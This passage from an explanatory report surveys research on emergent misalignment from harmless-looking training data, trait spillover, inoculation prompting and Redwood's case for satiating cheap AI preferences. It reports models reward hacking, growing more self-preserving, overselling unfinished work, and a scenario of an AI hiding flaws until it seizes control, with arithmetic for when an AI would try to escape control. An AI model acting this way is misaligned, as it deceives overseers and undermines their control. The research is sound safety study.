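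Domestication is the better comparison for these traits, but it is not very reassuring. Side effects are routine in breeding, the field Lande's equation came from, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that became poisonous while people were breeding them for other qualities. The simulated market was also a case of domestication, since the researchers set every payment and controlled every replacement. Anyone in their position would have had reason to change the payment rule long before accuracy fell to 10%, unless they checked only the total cost and not the answers.

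## Harmless-looking preferences that change other behaviour

Training a language model to have a harmless trait can change its other behaviour, and a developer who examines only the trait will miss the change.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the first case, in which GPT-4o, trained only on insecure code, suggested violence as a way to make quick money. A harm screen could have caught that training data, because insecure code is itself harmful. Later work produced a similar effect with data that should pass a harm screen.

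### Unpopular tastes and harmful answers

*Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, August 2025) reports an experiment from a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk. When asked about art or music, models that had become misaligned after training on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking tended to prefer things that most people dislike. This led Woodruff to test whether such preferences could also cause misalignment.

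In each training example, a user asks an open question about taste and the model gives an unpopular answer, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Domingues and colleagues report about 5,000 examples. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which also used such data, the tastes cover visual art, music, colours, architecture and atmosphere, and range from mild to passionate. Woodruff chose some unpopular preferences and had Claude Sonnet 4 suggest more. None of the prompts used to generate the data mentioned harmful behaviour.

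After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time, on average, to the questions from the original work on insecure code. As a control, Woodruff trained the model on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force. This caused notably less misalignment, so simply having opinions about art was not the main cause. Longer examples in which the model explained its tastes had a similar effect to the original ones, even when it expressed those tastes mildly. The results also held for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model. Unlike in subliminal learning, the model that wrote the examples had no misalignment to pass on.

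Passing each of the 5,000 examples in a harm screen would have been correct, because the harm came from what the model learned from them together.

### Competing explanations

Among other explanations, readers of Woodruff's note suggested that the model might have taken on an edgy character who enjoys flouting norms. Training a model on the same unpopular tastes, expressed sheepishly, could test this, because someone who is embarrassed to like a widely mocked band probably just likes it, whereas someone who names it with a smirk wants a reaction. If the misalignment disappeared, the defiance would have caused it, rather than the tastes.

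Another reader asked whether the model had learned to say unpopular things, some of which happen to be harmful. Selling fake designer handbags, for example, is both unpopular and harmful. One could test this with questions where the popular answer is the worse one. For example, Claude considered "follow your passion" popular but poor career advice. The model would still advise against it if it had learned to be unpopular, but might start recommending it if it had learned to be harmful.

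The data may also have weakened the model's safety training because it was unusual. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B on the unpopular tastes and found misalignment in 5.88% of its coherent answers. Training on a scatological dataset (crude jokes about bodily functions), which would also be unusual, gave a similar figure, 4.52%. Woodruff's control doesn't fully rule this out. A model presumably predicts popular tastes better than unpopular ones, so training on them may change its weights less.

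The percentages are uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different AI judges and cut-off rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Comparisons within one study, such as Woodruff's between popular and unpopular tastes, are therefore more reliable than any single figure.

The format of the data matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote the aesthetic examples as short computer programs that return a favourite kind of music. They made similar changes to datasets of bad medical advice and insecure code, keeping the content the same, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In its original format, the aesthetic data changed Qwen2.5-32B in much the same way as bad medical advice. The internal directions associated with misalignment in the models trained on these two datasets had a cosine similarity of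 0.80, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This is evidence against the explanation that unusual data merely weakens a model's earlier training, and suggests that training on aesthetic preferences changes something in the model that plainly harmful data also changes.

### Measuring spillover between 24 traits

Woodruff tested one link that researchers already had reason to suspect. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Hunter, Terry and colleagues measured the links among 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, sycophancy and claiming to be sentient. They tried to strengthen each trait in turn, using a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, though they did not use every method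 on every model.

Another AI scored each model's answers from 0 to 100 for every trait, with at least 100 test questions per trait. Spillover from trait A to trait B is then

score for B after training for A − score for B before

Before subtracting, the researchers put the scores on a logarithmic scale that stretches both ends, so a rise from 90 to 99 counts for nearly as much as a rise from 50 to 90. They then divided by the trait's standard deviation to make results comparable across traits.

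The average side effect was typically about a quarter as large as the effect on the trait the researchers were trying to strengthen. They tested several ways to predict the side effects of supervised fine-tuning and scored each by rank correlation, which is 1 if a method puts all the effects in the right order and 0 if it does no better than chance.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with measured spillover |
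|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Average side effect of training for other traits | 0.58 |
| A system prompt that asks for the trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |
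| The effect in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

The human correlations come from psychology, which finds, for instance, that people who score high for honesty and humility tend to score low for narcissism. Hunter and colleagues had Claude turn such findings into predictions for the models. The correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the ranking, though the correlation rose to 0.41 for the pairs with the strongest human evidence. The predictions failed badly for cooperation. Training models to be cooperative made them less agreeable, less caring towards users, more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

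To see what fine-tuning does regardless of the trait, Hunter and colleagues trained models on data designed to elicit nothing in particular. The resulting changes had a correlation of 0.34 with the spillover from training for specific traits. The average side effect of training for all the other traits had a higher correlation, 0.58. (The researchers call this average "drift", but it is a consistent shift, whereas this report has so far used the word for chance changes.) A correlation of 0.58 means that someone who didn't know which trait the researchers had trained could still account for about a third, rather than 58%, of the variation in the ranking.

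In Qwen3.5-9B, the average shift after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the assistant and its base model. Fine-tuning may therefore undo some of the post-training that made the model an assistant, whatever the new data is about. The model became more likely to claim sentience, refused fewer harmful requests and showed less concern for the user.

This makes some of the more alarming results harder to interpret. Across the three models, fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations. But in Qwen3.5-9B, training for other traits raised it by 0.56 on average, so much of the increase may be unrelated to cooperation. The largest effect of a benign trait on a concerning one came from training models to claim sentience, which raised self-preservation by 1.10.

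### Why the effects are lopsided

After supervised fine-tuning, the effect of training one trait on another only weakly predicted the reverse effect, with a correlation of 0.18. For example, training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. This differs from the equation for correlated traits, which implies symmetrical spillover because the same covariance links two traits in both directions. A developer therefore can't reliably identify harmless-looking traits that lead to power-seeking by training a test model to be power-seeking and seeing which traits change with it.

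Part of the explanation may be a general shift that any fine-tuning causes. Suppose this shift raises compliance with harmful requests by 0.5 and leaves risk-taking unchanged. Training for risk-taking will then appear to increase compliance, but training for compliance won't appear to increase risk-taking.

The training examples also show more than the intended trait. An answer written to sound cooperative may also be unusually brisk or confident, and answers written to show other traits may have different extra features. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate these cues from links inside the model. In an earlier version of the study, a small Llama model was trained on ordinary answers from each of three other models. It moved strongly towards the habits of one and barely towards those of another.

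A trait's score also can't fall much when the model almost never shows that trait. The researchers excluded the clearest cases of this, so it probably explains little of the remaining asymmetry.

With reinforcement learning, the reverse effects were much better predictors, with a correlation of 0.56. This is possibly because the model learns from its own answers instead of another model's text, so it would pick up fewer unrelated habits. The study did not test this explanation.

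### Training as a change of character

A popular explanation for spillover is that training changes a model's whole persona, the character it plays when it answers. According to the persona selection model, an account published on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2026, a language model learns many characters from human writing, and post-training makes some of them more likely. Training on an example of one behaviour makes every character who might behave that way more likely, along with everything else those characters tend to do.

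Suppose 1% of a model's possible characters are contrarians, who state an unpopular taste half the time, while the others do so 5% of the time. Each unpopular taste in the training data multiplies the odds that the model is a contrarian by ten. The probability rises to about 9% after one example and 91% after three. If contrarians also like to give harmful advice, the model will give more of it, even though no example contained any. Popular tastes would make a contrarian less likely, which fits Woodruff's control. Real training adjusts weights in small steps and doesn't calculate these odds, but it could have a similar effect.

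In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) broke GPT-4o's activations down into features, each a direction that tends to go with a recognisable kind of text. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain. Weakening it in models trained on bad advice or insecure code suppressed their misalignment. This shows that the feature can cause misalignment, but the researchers did not test models trained on unpopular tastes.

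Hunter and colleagues also found some support for personas. The traits formed three groups that were similar in all three models. For example, narcissism was in the same group as power-seeking, risk-taking and sycophancy, and caring about the user was in the same group as agreeableness.

Hunter and colleagues' main evidence against a simple version of the persona selection model is that spillover depends on the training method. If training mainly selected a character, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait should have similar side effects. But the side effects of the two methods had a correlation of only 0.42, compared with 0.71 for fine-tuning on different models. The two methods may select different characters who share the trait, but the model then needs to specify which character each method selects before it can predict anything. Hunter and colleagues conclude that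 the model points in the right direction but is far from complete.

Li and colleagues raise a different objection. Models trained on insecure code misbehaved most on prompts that the original model had represented internally as similar to the training data. The correlation between distance from the training data and "evilness" averaged −0.75, compared with −0.08 when the original models were told to be evil. A model that had fully become a villain should misbehave as widely as one told to play a villain. The result counts against a complete change of character, but it is compatible with a persona that appears mostly in contexts similar to the training data.

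### Predicting side effects before training

Developers would benefit from knowing about a side effect before they train on the data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Anthropic, where a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 turned out to increase dishonesty. Anthropic used the finding to improve the training of its next model, Opus 4.8.

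Ye and colleagues collected 6,575 small datasets that each made a model more likely to show at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. They showed machine-learning researchers some of these datasets and asked which behaviour each would cause. Because many datasets caused several behaviours, a random guess would have been right 50% of the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

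The model's lead is smaller than it looks, because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets caused. Most of its correct answers other than the intended behaviour were this one. It still named the intended behaviour in 57% of cases, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for a random guess. Larger models were not reliably better. The collection also favours surprising cases, so people may do better on ordinary training data. But participants chose from a list of eight behaviours, whereas a developer has to think of the possible side effects first.

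Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activations on test questions before fine-tuning could also predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Li and colleagues' distance measure works similarly. A developer can use it to rank which questions need the most careful testing, but the ranking does not show whether a new dataset will cause misalignment at all.

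Even a good forecast would not replace testing. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety evaluations after any fine-tuning, however benign the data. These evaluations need to be broad, because Domingues and colleagues found that training on insecure code had no effect, on average, on answers to the standard eight questions about misalignment but clearly increased discrimination.

### How large and lasting the effects are

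Many of the effects are small, and they differ greatly between models. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and scored each model by its increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible. A model that misbehaved in 20% of answers before training and 28% after would score 0.1, because it rose 8 points out of a possible 80. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 on average, although part of this may reflect lost ability. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.079, mostly because of increased deception, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. The Qwen result may be an artefact, since the training method changed only parts of that model's unusual architecture. Training on the same questions with good answers had almost no effect.

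Experiments also exaggerate the problem by training a model on only one kind of example. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data and found that misalignment appeared only when about a quarter of the health advice, or three-quarters of the code, was bad. A few hundred odd remarks about music would presumably do far less in a large and varied training set than in Woodruff's experiment. Ye and colleagues warn that their datasets are small and synthetic, that the behaviours often appear at modest rates, and that some effects vanish when someone repeats the training.

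Emergent misalignment can also be easy to reverse. In a study by Wang and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced this to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%. Developers normally train on a lot of good data, so they may often repair this damage without knowing it occurred.

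But the repair can be incomplete. The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the advice had suppressed the wider misbehaviour more than the insecure coding behind it. Not all benign data helps, either. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after a few steps of training on harmless text written by people. They also caution that their result covers only this type of misalignment, so light fine-tuning may not fix others.

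### Causing harm and sharing a cause with it

GPT-4o's flattery caused harm directly when it encouraged people to make bad decisions, but a fondness for recorder solos is harmless in itself. If the persona account is right, the same change in the model produces both the fondness and the harmful advice, and neither causes the other.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers some evidence that a model can have some odd tastes without the harmful behaviour that came with them in Woodruff's experiment. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes with added defences against misalignment. The defences were very effective, yet the model's tastes remained less mainstream than those of the original GPT-4.1. However, the model learned fewer unpopular tastes than it would have without the defences, so the experiment doesn't show that taste and misalignment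 are fully independent.

What a developer should fix depends on whether the trait causes the harm or both come from the same cause. Suppressing a trait that causes harm reduces the harm. But if the two only share a cause, telling the model never to discuss music would hide its taste and leave the harmful advice as common as before. The developer would have to change whatever produced both, and could then ignore any odd tastes that remained.

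A harmless trait that shares a cause with harmful behaviour can be a useful warning sign, though usually a weak one. Suppose 1% of candidate models are misaligned, and odd tastes appear in 80% of those but only 5% of the rest. A model with odd tastes would then have about a 14% chance of being misaligned, which is high enough to justify more tests but far too low to reject the model for its tastes alone.

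## Removing one trait while keeping the rest: inoculation prompting

A developer could try to remove a trait by training the model on other things. In 2026, researchers at Redwood Research tested this on copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They gave each copy a behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger. The 15 behaviours included mentioning cats, bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge and insulting the user. The researchers then trained each copy on pirate-style answers to ordinary questions, and measured how much of the behaviour remained and how much the model's mathematical ability had declined.

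The result depended on how the model had acquired the behaviour. When it came from a fixed system prompt, pirate training removed it with little loss of performance, probably because the model learned to ignore the prompt. Behaviours trained into all the weights lasted much longer than those trained in with low-rank adapters. In these hardest cases, pirate training cut the behaviour by only about 25% on average before the mathematics score fell by 10%. That is a poor result, since replacing one answer in ten with gibberish would cut both by 10%.

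The researchers built these models to be persistent, and the trigger never appeared in the pirate data. A quirk that arose by accident may be weaker, and if it shows up in ordinary conversation, later training has more chances to correct it. The 25% figure is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast.

Unrelated training can also make a trait look gone when it isn't. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat answers. The models could pass the standard questions about misalignment but still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the code training, for instance when they were asked to answer as a Python string. The quick repairs that Wang and colleagues reported may therefore have been less complete than they looked.

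### Asking for the trait during training

Inoculation prompting targets a particular trait, and does so by asking for it. Two groups tested the idea independently and published in October 2025 under the same main title. Daniel Tan and colleagues wrote one *Inoculation Prompting*, which used Woodruff's unpopular tastes among other data, and Nevan Wichers and colleagues wrote the other *Inoculation Prompting*. The method has four steps:

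1. The developer starts with training examples that show both a wanted and an unwanted trait.
2. To each prompt, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and leaves the answers as they are.
3. The model trains on these examples in the usual way.
4. In use, the model gets ordinary prompts without the instruction.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with short mathematics questions whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from this data and used them in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model replied in English in those conversations, still often in capitals. When they inoculated against capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

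Inoculation prompting also works when the two habits appear in different answers. A model trained on half Spanish and half French answers used Spanish about 60% of the time. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half made the model reliably answer in French.

### Why asking for a trait can prevent it

Supervised fine-tuning changes a model more when the model gave the example a low probability. In the simplest case, training directly adjusts the log-odds of answering in Spanish, and each Spanish example raises them by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave to Spanish. If the model would have used Spanish once in 1,000 answers, 1 − *p* is 0.999. If an instruction raises *p* to 98%, 1 − *p* falls to 0.02, so the push towards Spanish is about a fiftieth as strong. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so training pushes the model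 towards them as hard as before.

Tan and colleagues propose roughly this explanation, and several of their experiments support it. In Qwen2.5-7B, capitalised English answers quickly became very probable during inoculated training, while the probability of Spanish answers without capitals soon levelled off. The meaning of the instruction also mattered. In training on insecure code, a prompt that described subtle errors in the code prevented wider misalignment, but a similar prompt that did not mention the errors failed to prevent it.

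The researchers also taught a model an invented association, that an assistant called Bob answers in Spanish and one called Alice answers in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, though it had not done so before the model learned the association. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so the explanation is still incomplete.

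### Results beyond Spanish and capitals

Tan and colleagues then tested the method on emergent misalignment, using datasets of insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. One instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced misalignment from all three datasets, and the models kept the narrow behaviour they had learned. With the tastes, the method preserved the harmless trait and blocked the harm that came with it, which would suit a developer who doesn't mind the quirk. This result is further evidence for the persona account, because an instruction about malice should make no difference unless training on odd tastes had been making the model more malicious.

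Wichers and colleagues asked whether a model could still learn a useful skill from flawed examples. They tested four kinds:

| Model and training data | Unwanted trait | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B, programming answers written only to pass the visible test | Reward hacking | Fewer hacks and more correct programs |
| Llama 3 8B, restaurant reviews with high scores whenever they mention ambience | Judging reviews by whether they mention ambience | The best instruction restored most of the lost accuracy |
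| Gemma 2B, mathematics in which the user is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Most instructions that treated the user as right reduced it, usually with a small loss of accuracy |
| Qwen 2 7B, persuasive but abusive Reddit replies | Abuse | Four of five instructions reduced it |

In the first test, two of the four instructions left the model better at programming than it was before training, even though every training example was a hack. The model could still learn from these examples how to write correct syntax and follow a request.

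Changing the prompt between training and use might by itself weaken whatever a model has learned. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, for example, a goblin habit taught under a distinctive prompt stayed mostly confined to that prompt. Wichers and colleagues tested for this effect with irrelevant instructions, such as one against using the programming language C#. These worked much less well, so the change of prompt alone cannot explain most of their results.

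Both groups tested inoculation only in supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic has since used it in reinforcement learning for its production models. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%.

### Naming the right trait, and losing a related one

Developers can inoculate only against a trait that they can describe accurately before training. In the mathematics test, a model trained with instructions to praise the user praised users less but still agreed with their wrong answers. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

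A developer can choose an instruction by trying several on the untrained model and picking the one that brings out the trait most strongly. How strongly an instruction brought out the trait correlated with how well it worked, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90, except in one model that didn't follow the instructions at all.

Wichers and colleagues also give a rough formula for how much a trait changes in ordinary use:

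change = *k* × (level in the training answers − level in the untrained model under the instruction)

Here *k* is the share of the change learned under the instruction that carries over to ordinary prompts, and it was usually close to 1 in their tests. Suppose the training answers score 90 out of 100 for playfulness, and the untrained model scores 85 when asked to be playful. Training under that instruction then adds only 5 points of playfulness, and with *k* = 1, all 5 carry over to ordinary prompts.

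The formula applies to every trait the instruction affects, including wanted ones. Suppose the developer wants empathy, and the training answers score 80 on it while the untrained model scores 40. If an instruction to be playful also raises the model's empathy score to 75, training adds 5 points of empathy instead of 40.

Something like this happened when the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful. Inoculating against playfulness worked, but it also prevented the model from learning empathy. With answers that were playful and brief, inoculating against brevity removed almost all of it and kept most of the playfulness, because asking for a short answer does little to make the answer playful. A developer can look for such links before training by giving the model the instruction and measuring how strongly its answers show the traits worth keeping.

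### Traits that come back under other prompts

Inoculation often ties a trait to certain prompts instead of removing it. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes *secure* code could still bring out the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same problem with three datasets. Prompts similar in form to the original instruction triggered misalignment even when they were harmless or meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers that included reasoning, made this less common but didn't eliminate it.

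The triggers are hard to guess from their wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to bring a trait back when it produces activations similar to those of the original instruction, and that similar wording is only a partial guide. A stray mention of a goblin in response to a strange prompt hardly matters, but flattery that returns when a user phrases something in a certain way could do serious harm.

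In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem with a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They give these examples varied, ordinary prompts and repeat them until they make up a quarter of training. The other training examples keep the inoculation instruction. The clean examples directly show the model how to behave when it isn't asked for the unwanted trait.

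In six tests where only 5% of the original data was clean, this method left less of the unwanted trait than plain inoculation in every case and kept more of the wanted one on average. Mistakenly treating a flawed example as clean brought back much more of the unwanted trait, while mistakenly inoculating a clean example did little harm. Inoculating is therefore the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example.

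Instructions can't bring out some traits, because the model refuses or lacks the ability. For these, Riché and colleagues train a low-rank adapter to show the unwanted trait, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns the task. They then discard the first adapter. In one test, the training answers were in French and in a cipher that the model didn't know. With the frozen adapter attached, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas plain inoculation failed. On average across nine tests, the adapters gave a better balance between the wanted and unwanted traits than earlier methods, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

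*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the methods directly on a single task. The method with clean examples kept more of the wanted trait and less of the unwanted one than plain inoculation, reworded instructions or adapters did.

### Filtering, steering and changing the reward

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, compared inoculation with three other ways of blocking a trait:

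- **Token filtering** excludes the words that carry the trait from what the model learns.
- **Activation steering** adds a vector for the trait to the model's activations during training, so that the weights have less need to produce it.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to how strongly an answer shows the trait.

The researchers trained five traits into Llama-3.1-8B by replacing the answers to 5% of the prompts in a public post-training dataset. The traits were a habit of bringing up goblins, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoidance of conflict. All four methods could reduce the traits, but token filtering was less reliable for every trait except the goblin habit. That habit consists of particular words, which is why OpenAI could filter creature words from its data. An answer may be overconfident only because it leaves out a word like "perhaps",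 so a token filter has little to remove.

The ranking changed for faults that were already in the dataset. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best against heavy formatting, such as bold text, tables and emojis. But targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, because the detectors responded to a general style. Detectors built from narrower features inside the model had fewer side effects but removed less of the target.

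The same dataset also taught models to comply with harmful requests. Reward shaping corrected this most consistently across four models, while inoculation did not consistently help. None of the methods reliably stopped the model from flattering users who asked about physics. The model already flattered people on many subjects before this stage of training, and only a small part of the new data reinforced it. Raising the penalty hardly changed the flattery and eventually reduced the model's general ability.

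Blocking a trait during training is also different from removing one the model already has. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared inoculation with a form of activation steering and found that both kept a model from acquiring an "evil" persona, but steering could also substantially reduce existing traits. Steering may therefore be the better choice for a quirk inherited from an earlier version of the model.

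### Rewarding good traits directly

OpenAI has tried the opposite approach of strengthening wanted traits to see whether unwanted ones decline. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure. They mixed a small amount of this data into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of training without it.

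The model with the added data did better on 44 of 53 tests, which covered deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and other faults. Training on health conversations alone improved behaviour on unrelated subjects, and training without health or science conversations still improved answers about health. Good behaviour spread from a narrow set of examples, the reverse of emergent misalignment. However, the count treats small and large improvements alike, and many of the tests measure related things, so it is weaker evidence than 44 independent improvements would be.

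The improvements also lasted through harmful prompts and further training. Prompts that told the model to play a harmful character had less effect on it, while prompts for helpful behaviour worked as well as before. Later training on bad medical advice did much less damage to its behaviour on other subjects. But the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning may account for some of the difference.

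Rewarding good traits doesn't target harmless quirks, so a model can be honest and open to correction and still keep mentioning goblins. If the graders happened to prefer answers with some quirk, this training could strengthen the quirk and make it harder to remove. The training may not stop overselling either. The GPT-5.6 models, released after this work, still oversold incomplete file reviews, although it is unclear whether OpenAI had trained them this way.

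### What a reviewer has to notice first

The methods differ in how much someone must know about a trait before training begins.

| Method | What the reviewer must already have |
|---|---|
| Unrelated training | Nothing, but the trait may survive |
| Inoculation prompting | A description that makes the model show the trait |
| Inoculation with clean examples | The description, plus a few examples that clearly lack the trait |
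| Inoculation adapter | Examples that show the trait |
| Steering or reward shaping | Examples with and without the trait, to build a vector or detector |
| Token filtering | The words that carry the trait |
| Rewarding good traits | A list of good traits and a way to grade them |

Bhalla and colleagues also offer a way to find traits that nobody has thought of. They compare the internal features that preferred and rejected answers activate in preference data, and predict that training will strengthen the features more common in the preferred answers. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed for broad response habits, and 58% for habits tied to particular kinds of prompt, such as flattery about physics.

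OpenAI made a similar comparison when it traced the goblins to the Nerdy reward, but only after the habit had spread. A search before training could have listed goblins among the likely changes, but someone would still have had to read the list and object to them.

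## Satisfying harmless preferences instead of removing them

A developer who finds an unwanted preference in a model could satisfy it instead of removing it, if doing so takes few resources. Alex Mallen, who co-wrote the behavioral selection model, argued for this in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026).

### The case for satiation

The argument has two premises and a qualified conclusion:

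1. Some unintended preferences are cheap to satisfy.
2. If developers leave such a preference unsatisfied, getting around their control may become the AI's best way to satisfy it.
3. Developers should therefore consider satisfying it, as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously, the AI stays useful, and satisfying it doesn't substantially risk making the AI more ambitiously misaligned.

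Mallen's main candidate for a preference that is easy to satisfy is a fitness-seeker's wish for reward. If an AI wants a grader to give its work a high score, the developer can arrange that very easily. If it wants training to reinforce its behaviour, the developer can compute the update and never deploy the updated weights. Some existing models have also shown what may be a preference for not being retired, or for keeping a public voice through a blog.

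Other preferences are harder or riskier to satisfy than they sound. An AI may want reward because reward would bring it long-term power, or it may want influence over the weights of the models a company uses for its most important work. Developers also can't reliably satisfy a preference about distant places or the far future, which they don't control.

Mallen explains the second premise by comparing these preferences to hunger. Evolution made people care a lot about food. They can still be good people, but almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat. Stable societies therefore try to let people meet their basic needs honestly.

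A hungry dog may obey its trainer better than a well-fed one, but only while obedience is the best way to get food. It becomes less obedient when the trainer can't see it or when there is a spilled bag of food nearby. Developers are in a similar position to the trainer when they ask an AI for safety research they can't check, because the AI may be able to earn a high score without doing the work properly.

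Punishing misbehaviour can make this worse. In a scenario by Ajeya Cotra, an AI called Alex hides flaws in its work to earn more reward, and developers train against every case they catch. Each round makes Alex better at escaping notice, until it is confident enough to seize control. Mallen argues that if Alex had received nearly full reward for every task in which developers caught no subversion, it would have had much less to gain by hiding anything.

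The second premise doesn't apply to every trait. Nothing suggests, for example, that OpenAI's models would have given anything up to keep their goblin metaphors. A habit like this gives a model no reason to work against its developer, and it involves no preference to satisfy. Many harmless-looking traits are probably habits, so satiation is relevant only to the minority that an AI would give something up to act on.

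### How much is enough

Mallen proposes finding out how much an AI needs by offering it real choices on real tasks. One option is a guaranteed payment, S. The other is a gamble with a high chance, such as 99%, of whichever easy-to-grant outcome the AI wants most, and otherwise a neutral outcome, such as no payment. The developer adjusts S until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two.

Suppose an AI wants high scores from a grader that marks from 0 to 100. The gamble gives it a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of 0, and the developer varies the certain score:

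| Certain score offered | What the AI chooses |
|---|---|
| 70 | The gamble |
| 85 | The gamble |
| 90 | Either, about equally often |
| 95 | The certain score |

A guaranteed 90 points is therefore worth about 99% as much to this AI as 100 points. The developer can give it 90 points for every task in which it appears to cooperate, and use the last 10 as a bonus for good work.

The gamble stands in for an attempt to escape the developer's control, which might get the AI everything it wants or nothing. If all its unintended preferences are cheap, the AI should make such an attempt only if

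chance of success > 0.99 × its confidence that the developer will pay

At 90% confidence, the threshold is about 89%. If the AI instead expected an ordinary score, which it valued only 30% as much as a perfect one, any chance above 30% would be enough. Trust matters as much as the size of the payment, because the threshold falls to about 50% at 50% confidence.

The test has two weaknesses. In the test, the developer states the odds of the gamble, but in a real attempt to escape control the AI would have to estimate its own chance of success, and today's AIs often seem overconfident. The method also assumes that the developer can satisfy the preference separately in each task. If an AI wants its weights stored permanently, the developer can only decide that once, so it can't honestly offer a series of different deals. The developer would have to rely on hypothetical choices or on what the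 AI reports about itself.

### When Mallen would use it

Mallen says "avoiding unintended motivations should be our first line of defense", and would ideally slow AI development to make that possible. Satiation is for cases where prevention has failed and the people who care about safety can't stop development. It would also work only for a limited time, because an AI vastly more powerful than humanity might take control however well developers had treated it.

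Satisfying a harmless preference is most promising for an AI that mostly wants to help and is too weak to overpower its developers, but does sloppy safety research because it wants to score well. If it were guaranteed a high score, it would have less reason to make unfinished work look finished. Mallen suggests dropping the bonus altogether for work that is hard to check, so that the AI doesn't need to think about what a grader would like.

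Greenblatt suspects that most overselling by coding agents comes from trained habits. If so, guaranteeing them a score might do little to reduce it. Mallen likewise expects some reward hacking to be hardwired.

The hardest condition to check is that the AI has little ambition. If 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a wish for power, satisfying the 90% means that the wish for power drives most of what the AI does. Similarly, a government that feeds people who are determined to overthrow it gives them more time to organise. The AI would still have a reason to avoid being caught misbehaving, since it would lose what the developers give it, but developers need good evidence that little ambition remains.

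### Objections and replies

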